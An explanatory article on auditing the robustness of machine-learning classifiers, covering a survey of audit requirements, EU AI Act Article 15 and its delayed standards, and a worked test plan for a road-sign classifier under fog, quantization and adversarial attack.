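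Software updates can also change test results. In May 2022, the RobustBench team discovered that its software had been unnecessarily resizing and cropping corrupted ImageNet images. Fixing this changed the order of the top two models, although neither model had changed. Owotogbe and colleagues therefore recommend recording the tool's exact version, its settings, the library versions and the test date.

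### What an auditor needs

An audit checks whether the evidence supports a particular claim. The claim should specify a system, a condition and a pass mark, as in "The classifier keeps at least 90% accuracy on this test set under Gaussian noise of this strength." A claim such as "The classifier is robust" is too vague to audit because it gives no condition or pass mark.

In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) listed what a method for such audits should include. They screened 2,890 publications, kept 74, and extracted passages on how to define, test, document or monitor robustness. Grouping similar passages produced 43 requirements. They then invited 1,720 people with relevant experience to rate each one, and 128 gave usable answers. Of the 5,504 ratings, 81.2% were "agree" or "strongly agree". Comments from two respondents led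 to a 44th requirement, on outside suppliers.

Several of the requirements concern the evidence an auditor should be able to see:

- the limits of the claim, including which disturbances the tests left out and why
- the origin, processing, labelling and known gaps of the test data
- the tools used, with their versions, main settings and limitations
- logs and monitoring results from the system in use
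- the outside models, data and services on which the system depends

What an auditor can check depends on the access they have. Black-box access is enough to measure flip rates or run Square Attack, while gradient attacks and most verifiers need white-box access to the weights. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for additional access to code, documents, data and the developer's own test results. An auditor needs these to trace where training data came from, for example when checking for hidden triggers.

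The high level of agreement is less impressive than it looks because few professionals would object to statements such as "data should be checked for errors", and people who care about audits were probably more likely to answer. The literature search also required words such as "interview" or "survey", so it left out much of the technical work on attacks and proofs. Nobody has yet tried the list in a real audit, and it doesn't set pass marks, which a law or technical standard might supply.

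### What EU law and standards require

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit assessment and medical devices. Article 15 of the Act requires these systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life cycle. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate their systems are and how they measured this.

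The article treats accidents and attacks separately. Its robustness rules require a system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which a backup or fail-safe plan can help achieve. If the system keeps learning in use, its developers must also limit the risk of biased outputs feeding back into it. The cybersecurity rules require the system to resist outsiders who try to exploit its weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and adversarial examples. The article doesn't specify a perturbation budget, an attack to test with or a minimum score. It leaves measurement to benchmarks that the Commission must encourage others to develop.

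These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One stated reason was that technical standards were delayed. The Act still mostly does not apply directly to some products, including cars, but the laws for those products will include matching requirements later.

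The standards are supposed to define "appropriate" in terms a company can test. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, once the Commission has reviewed a standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. In October 2025, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. They published one on quality management this year, and in May they sent their members a draft on cybersecurity, *prEN 18282* (2026), for comment.

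Work on robustness is further behind, and developers still have no finished European standard for testing it under the Act. On its *AI trustworthiness framework* page, the German standards body DIN titles Part 2 of a planned series "Accuracy and robustness" and expects a draft in January 2027, but the summary describes transparency. StandICT.eu's page of the same name lists Part 2 as "Transparency", and DIN lists a separate part on accuracy that began in August 2026. The committee seems to be dividing the material differently.

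The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving that a neural network is robust, according to Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* page. A company that uses it still has to decide which property to prove and over what range of inputs.

### An illustration: testing a road-sign classifier

This example plan uses invented numbers and is not a legal or industry standard. A team has trained a classifier to read road signs and will compress it to 8-bit precision to run in a car. The team has 5,000 test photographs, including 400 of stop signs, and writes down every stopping rule before testing starts.

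| Stage | Perturbation | Measure | Comparison | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training | Moderate fog; AutoAttack at 4/255 | Stop-sign errors in fog; robust accuracy | The previous released model, on the same photographs | Retrain if more than 12 of 400 foggy stop signs are wrong, or if robust accuracy is lower than before |
| After quantization | Rounding of the weights, with and without fog | Flips in each direction | The full-precision model, photograph by photograph | Reject the file if it breaks the 12-error limit, or if losses exceed gains by more than chance explains |
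| In use | Real weather, dirt and damage to signs | Share of signs whose label changes as the car approaches | The same share on test drives | If the share rises sharply, label 400 recent stop signs by hand, and withdraw the classifier if more than 12 are wrong |

The limit of 12 errors comes from the sample size. If the true error rate were 5%, a test of 400 signs would produce 12 or fewer errors only about 4% of the time, so a pass is good evidence that the rate is below 5%. A classifier with a true error rate of 2% would pass about 94% of the time.

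The team should also try an attack designed for the model being tested. If this attack brings robust accuracy more than one percentage point below AutoAttack's result, the team should keep strengthening the attack before reporting a figure. To check that the model is not too stable, the team should also digitally change "30" to "80" on speed-limit signs and confirm that the model's prediction changes too.

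Suppose that after quantization, 45 answers on the 5,000 foggy photographs change from right to wrong and 15 change from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by only 0.6 points, but if both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 tests, so the team rejects the quantized model. The team also repeats the attacks on every compressed version. Rounding the network's internal values can mask gradients, so the team makes adversarial examples on the full-precision model too and tries them on the compressed one.

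Once the classifier is in use, nobody knows the correct label for most signs, but a sign does not change as a car drives towards it. If the classifier reads "30" and then "80", at least one answer is wrong. The team counts each sign once because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. If labels change for 2% of signs on test drives and the cars pass 10,000 signs a day, the team would expect about 200 changes a day and could start labelling by hand when the count exceeds 242, three standard deviations higher. This check misses any sign that the classifier misreads the same way in every frame, as it might with a sticker placed to fool it, so the team also labels a small random sample each week. The classifier returns to the first stage when it gets a new camera, is used in a new country or is updated.
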